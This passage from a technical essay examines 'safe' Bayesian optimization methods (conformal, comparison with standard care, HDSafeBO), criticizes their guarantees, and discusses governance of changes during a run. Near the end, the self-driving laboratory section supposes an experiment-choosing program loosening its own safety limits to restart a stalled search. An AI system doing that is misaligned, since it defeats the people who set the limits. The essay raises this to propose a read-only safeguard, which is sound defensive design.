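| 6 | 1.14 | infinite |
| 7 | 0.97 | 2.17 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 13 | −0.06 | 0 |

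The algorithm returns to the seeds for five trials and then relaxes quickly. The proof uses only the return to the seeds. Whenever the excess reaches 1, the next trial takes place at a seed and causes no violation, so the excess stays bounded and the total number of violations stays within T·α. This holds whatever the shape of the safety function or the quality of the model, but it requires the seeds to be safe, because an unsafe seed would keep producing violations just when the algorithm relies on it.

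The guarantee limits the total number of violations but not when they occur. Clean trials leave room for later violations. After 50 clean trials, the excess is −8.6, and the algorithm could go through five violations in a row with a width factor of 0. Like an operator who takes a clean run as permission to loosen safety, the algorithm relaxes after clean trials, but its total violations are limited. It also tends to use up the violations it is allowed, because it keeps relaxing until one occurs.

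Starting with a width factor of 0 is itself a large risk. In the example function, the model's prior mean equals the threshold, so one good reading at the seed lifts the prediction slightly above the threshold everywhere. With no allowance for uncertainty, the algorithm can then try any setting, including those in the gap. A starting excess of 0.95 would avoid this by starting the width factor at 1.96, and would also raise the target slightly, to 9.1 percent.

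### Why the accepted rate cannot approach zero

For an accepted rate of 1 percent, the same formula gives (1 − 1 − 0.5) / 99, or −0.5 percent. A rate can't be negative, and a negative target breaks the mechanism because each clean trial then raises the excess by 0.01. The search becomes more cautious even without violations, and after 99 clean trials the excess reaches 1 and the search is back at its seeds. After a single violation, it returns to the seeds at once and never leaves them.

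In this case the run still has at most one violation, which is 1 percent of 100 trials, although the proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes a positive target. At an accepted rate of 0.5 percent, the guarantee fails because a single violation exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every accepted rate above zero, but it cannot hold for runs this short.

The target is positive only if T·α is greater than 1 + (1 − e₁)/η, which is 1.5 with the values above. An accepted rate of 1 percent therefore requires more than 150 trials, and a rate of 0.1 percent more than 1,500. A higher update rate or starting excess lowers the 1.5 toward 1, but never below 1. The method must therefore always allow for one violation in the run, so it can't be used where the first violation could kill someone.

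### Noise and test results

If the safety readings are noisy, the algorithm may miss a violation. Zhang and colleagues therefore count every reading below a stricter level as a violation. This level depends on the noise, the number of trials and the allowed probability δ of missing any violation. For 25 trials and a δ of 10 percent, it is about 2.6 noise standard deviations above the threshold. The violations then stay within the accepted rate with probability at least 1 − δ. To set the level, the operator needs an upper limit on how often large errors occur, or noise samples from which to estimate one. A safe seed with a thin margin will often count as a violation, which can keep the search at its seeds for a long time.

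In the first test, the model's length scale was three times the true one. Over 50 trials, with violations allowed in up to 30 percent of them, the conformal method stayed within its limit and settled at 97.5 percent of the best possible value. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all violations, had a violation rate above 30 percent for much of the run and settled at 94.5 percent of the best value. When the kernel was correct and the norm bound high enough, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83 percent of the best value in 20 trials. The conformal method, with a 10 percent violation rate allowed, reached 84.5 percent, so accepting violations gained almost nothing when SafeOpt's assumptions were true.

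Zhang and colleagues also used the MovieLens ratings, counting any film rated below 4 as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some unsafe films to the ten test users, while the conformal method kept unsafe recommendations within each accepted rate. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy readings, the conformal method met its limit at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was strong enough to make it cautious.

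### Comparison with standard care

In July 2026, Avery and colleagues extended this method to treatments that must not do much worse than standard care. Their estimated upper bound on the outcome of standard care is too low with some probability ε, and this can hide a violation. To compensate, the algorithm aims for a stricter rate,

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

If the accepted rate is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent, the stricter rate is about 4 percent. If the safety rule contains four such estimates, the stricter rate falls to about 1 percent.

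The adjustment makes low tolerances even harder to achieve. The paper opens with a blood-pressure trial that accepts violations in 1 percent of cases. With an ε of 1 percent, the value used in all the paper's experiments, α′ would be zero. With an ε of 0.1 percent, α′ would be 0.9 percent. The target would then be positive only if the trial had at least 167 patients, assuming an update rate of 2 and no starting excess.

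Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, the MovieLens ratings and synthetic functions, running each experiment ten times with an accepted violation rate of 10 percent. The method stayed below that limit, and most of the violations it counted were false alarms caused by its cautious estimate. Ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded the limit. When the researchers allowed the new choice to do somewhat worse than the standard one, the algorithm fell back on the standard less often and found better settings. With noisy data or a poor predictor, it fell back more often but stayed within the limit.

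The violation rate exceeded the limit when the test cases differed from the earlier data and the algorithm did not correct properly for the difference. Such a difference could arise when a clinical trial moves to a hospital with older patients. The proof also does not fully support the theorem. Under the theorem, every trial in a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but the proof relies on a result by Zhang and colleagues that limits only the violation rate over the whole run. The experiments involved no patients, and the researchers warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most medical uses.

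### Accepting whatever the model has not ruled out

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, relax the rule much further. Their algorithm, HDSafeBO, tunes systems with hundreds or thousands of adjustable quantities. Where SafeOpt asks whether the lower bound clears the threshold, HDSafeBO uses the upper bound and accepts a setting if

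μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ h.

A setting thus counts as safe unless the model assigns a high probability to its being unsafe. With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a width factor of 2, the upper bound is 2 at every setting far from the data. In the example function, the algorithm could try x = 8 first and find the separate safe region, but it could just as well try 5.5 first. To limit such jumps, the algorithm searches only a box around the best safe setting so far. The box doubles in width after a series of improvements and halves after a series of unsafe or unhelpful trials.

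In their first test, Wei and colleagues used random functions of 1,000 variables, of which only 40 affected the output. They tried to include SafeOpt, but it could not expand the safe set from the initial points. This is further evidence that SafeOpt's caution can stop a search completely, though one remark about one artificial problem does not show how often this happens.

HDSafeBO reached an average best value of 3.96, against 3.07 for the next best method. About 81 percent of its 500 trials were safe, slightly more than the 77 or 78 percent for the others. The threshold was −0.75, and for functions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 77 percent of all settings would be above it, so the other methods were about as safe as choosing settings at random. HDSafeBO still made roughly 95 unsafe trials per run.

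In a harder simulation, HDSafeBO had to make a model hand with 55 muscles turn a bottle upright by adjusting the controller's 3,575 parameters. No competing method improved on its starting point until the researchers gave it a reduced version of the problem, and even then HDSafeBO did better and made fewer unsafe trials.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. By the paper's proposition, a setting whose upper bound just reaches the threshold is safe with probability 1 − Φ(β), where β is the width factor and Φ(β) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below β. This probability is 50 percent for a width factor of 0, 16 percent for 1 and 2.3 percent for 2. The optimistic rule therefore applies only when the required probability of safety is below one half. An operator who required 90 percent would need a width factor of −1.28, which turns the upper bound into a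 lower bound. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they used a width factor of 2 in all their main experiments, for which the proposition supports only a 2.3 percent chance of safety in each trial.

Even this figure is an average over all the functions that are plausible under the model. SafeOpt's theorem treats the function as fixed and only the noise as random, as Fiedler and colleagues explain, so it covers each individual function that meets its assumptions. HDSafeBO does not offer that protection to a patient with an unusual response.

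Wei and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a paraplegic patient with electrodes on the spinal cord, aiming to activate individual leg muscles without activating others. The patient had 132 trials with settings from clinical practice, then 504 more in a month, 441 of them chosen by the algorithm. Control improved for seven of eight muscles. Three of the algorithm's choices counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but there was no pain or injury.

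The violation rate was 0.7 percent, far below the almost 98 percent that the guarantee would permit, but the optimistic rule can't explain the difference. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers allowed only electrode combinations consistent with clinical experience. They say the algorithm could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. In the bottle simulation, changing the width factor anywhere from 0 to 16 made little difference to the results, which also suggests that much of the protection came from something other than the rule.

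### Whether these methods are "safe"

Stenger and colleagues reserve the term "safe Bayesian optimization" for problems in which every trial must satisfy the constraint. HDSafeBO and the conformal method both have "safe" in their names, but neither fits that description. "Violation-limited" would describe the conformal method better. Even that term would overstate the safety of HDSafeBO with a width factor of 2, for which "optimistic constrained optimization" would be more informative to a hospital manager.

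There is a reasonable case for calling the conformal method "safe". Its 10 percent limit holds without a norm bound, which nobody can supply, whereas a SafeOpt run with a width factor of 2 has no valid limit. A proven limit of 10 percent may be more useful than a nominal 1 percent that rests on a guess. But the SafeOpt run may well cause fewer violations. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, about 4 percent of runs with that width factor had any violation, while a conformal run may have one in every ten trials. Calling both methods "safe" hides the operator's choice between a weak limit with a proof and a better record without one.

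### Keeping the rules fixed during a run

An operator can weaken a declared limit by extending or restarting the run. Extending a conformal run from 100 to 200 trials raises the permitted violations from 10 to 20. Restarting sets the count back to zero, so an operator who restarts whenever the allowance runs out has no limit. The operator should therefore fix the length of the run in advance and carry the count over to any restart. SafeOpt's failure probability, δ, should also be added up across restarts, because two runs with a δ of 5 percent each have a combined risk of up to 10 percent.

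The seeds, the threshold, the slope limit, the kernel and the width factor should also stay fixed during a run. The width factor may change by a formula chosen beforehand, as in the conformal method, but an operator should not lower it after looking at the safe set. According to Stenger and colleagues, wrong Gaussian process settings caused the safety violations that Wischnewski and colleagues reported in 2019, and many safe optimization studies keep these settings fixed. They add that it is not always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown function. Fixing a bad value preserves the error, so there has to be an orderly way to change it between runs.

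Anyone should be able to stop a run or tighten a limit immediately. Only changes that let the algorithm try more settings need approval.

### Approval and reasons

The approver should not gain from a better result, because an operator who keeps the gain and bears little of the harm may favour loosening the threshold even when it does more harm than good. In a company, the approver could be a safety engineer whose pay does not depend on yield. But an approver who is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for good settings may refuse changes that the evidence supports, and operators may then look for ways around the process. Setting a deadline for decisions and requiring reasons for refusals would reduce that risk.

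In the request, the operator should state what they have learned about safety since the last decision. New evidence about safety distinguishes a correction from a loosening, and a stalled search is not such evidence. In the reactor example, suppose a heat-balance calculation shows that the temperature margin falls by at most 3 degrees for each extra litre per hour, not 4. The new slope limit would extend the first certified range from 13 to 14 litres per hour. The operator would log both slope limits, the calculation, the approver's name and the state of the search at the time, including whether it had just stalled. A recent stall wouldn't invalidate the calculation, but a reviewer would want to check it more carefully.

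Each kind of change also requires rechecking the guarantee. After a change of threshold, the old uncertainty bounds are still valid, but someone has to explain why the new threshold protects against harm. A smaller width factor needs a new argument for the norm bound or the noise level. A new seed needs its own evidence. When a temporary relaxation ends, the operator has to remove every setting that was certified only under the looser threshold.

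### Models from chemical plants and medical devices

Chemical plants have worked with rules like these for decades. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety standard requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating instructions it alters, how long it will last and who must authorize it. The employer must also tell affected workers about the change and train them before the process starts up. Replacing a part with another that meets the same specification is exempt.

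The technical basis and the time limit fit safe optimization especially well. The technical basis is the evidence that distinguishes a correction from a loosening. The time limit guards against temporary relaxations quietly becoming permanent, as happened with the beam-loss thresholds at the Large Hadron Collider. But the standard does not require the person who authorizes a change to be independent of production. It also applies only above certain quantities of hazardous material, which excludes most laboratories, and a plant could easily treat a width factor as a software detail that needs no review.

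The US Food and Drug Administration regulates changes to medical devices differently. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. Under the agency's guidance for devices with AI software, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

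The advantage for safe optimization is that a team would have to write down the permitted changes before it knew whether the search would stall. For a brain stimulator, such a plan might allow the maximum current to rise in fixed steps, with a clinician present, after a set number of sessions without side effects. But planning ahead does not by itself turn loosening into correction. A plan to lower the threshold by 2 if the search stalls would be open and orderly, but it would still lower the threshold without evidence. There is no known plan that sets out in advance the permitted changes to a safe optimization algorithm's inputs.

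Self-driving laboratories have no known equivalent of either rule. The need is greater there because a program could change a limit and run the next experiment within seconds. A basic safeguard would let the program that chooses experiments read the safety inputs but not change them. A person would enter any change through a separate system, which would record it. This would prevent a program from loosening its own limits to get a search moving again, although people could still make bad decisions.

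### What to publish

Readers can judge a safety claim only if they know the inputs behind it. These details would fit on one page, but even the first SafeOpt paper left out its width factor.

| Input | What to report |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Each setting, the evidence that it is safe and its margin above the threshold |
| Threshold | The physical limit, the set limit and the number entered in the algorithm |
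| Width factor | The value or formula, with the norm bound, noise size and δ behind it |
| Slope limit | The value and its source, or a statement that the algorithm did not use one |
| Kernel | The type and length scale, and whether the program refitted them during the run |
| Accepted violations | The number, rate or probability, and the planned length of the run |
| Changes | Old and new values, date, reason, approver and state of the search |
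| Violations | How many and how large, counted against the original threshold as well as the current one |

Readers can see from a published number how much depends on other safeguards, although publishing the number does not make it valid. For example, Kirschner and colleagues reported their width factor of 1, so readers can judge whether their safety margins and protection system were enough.
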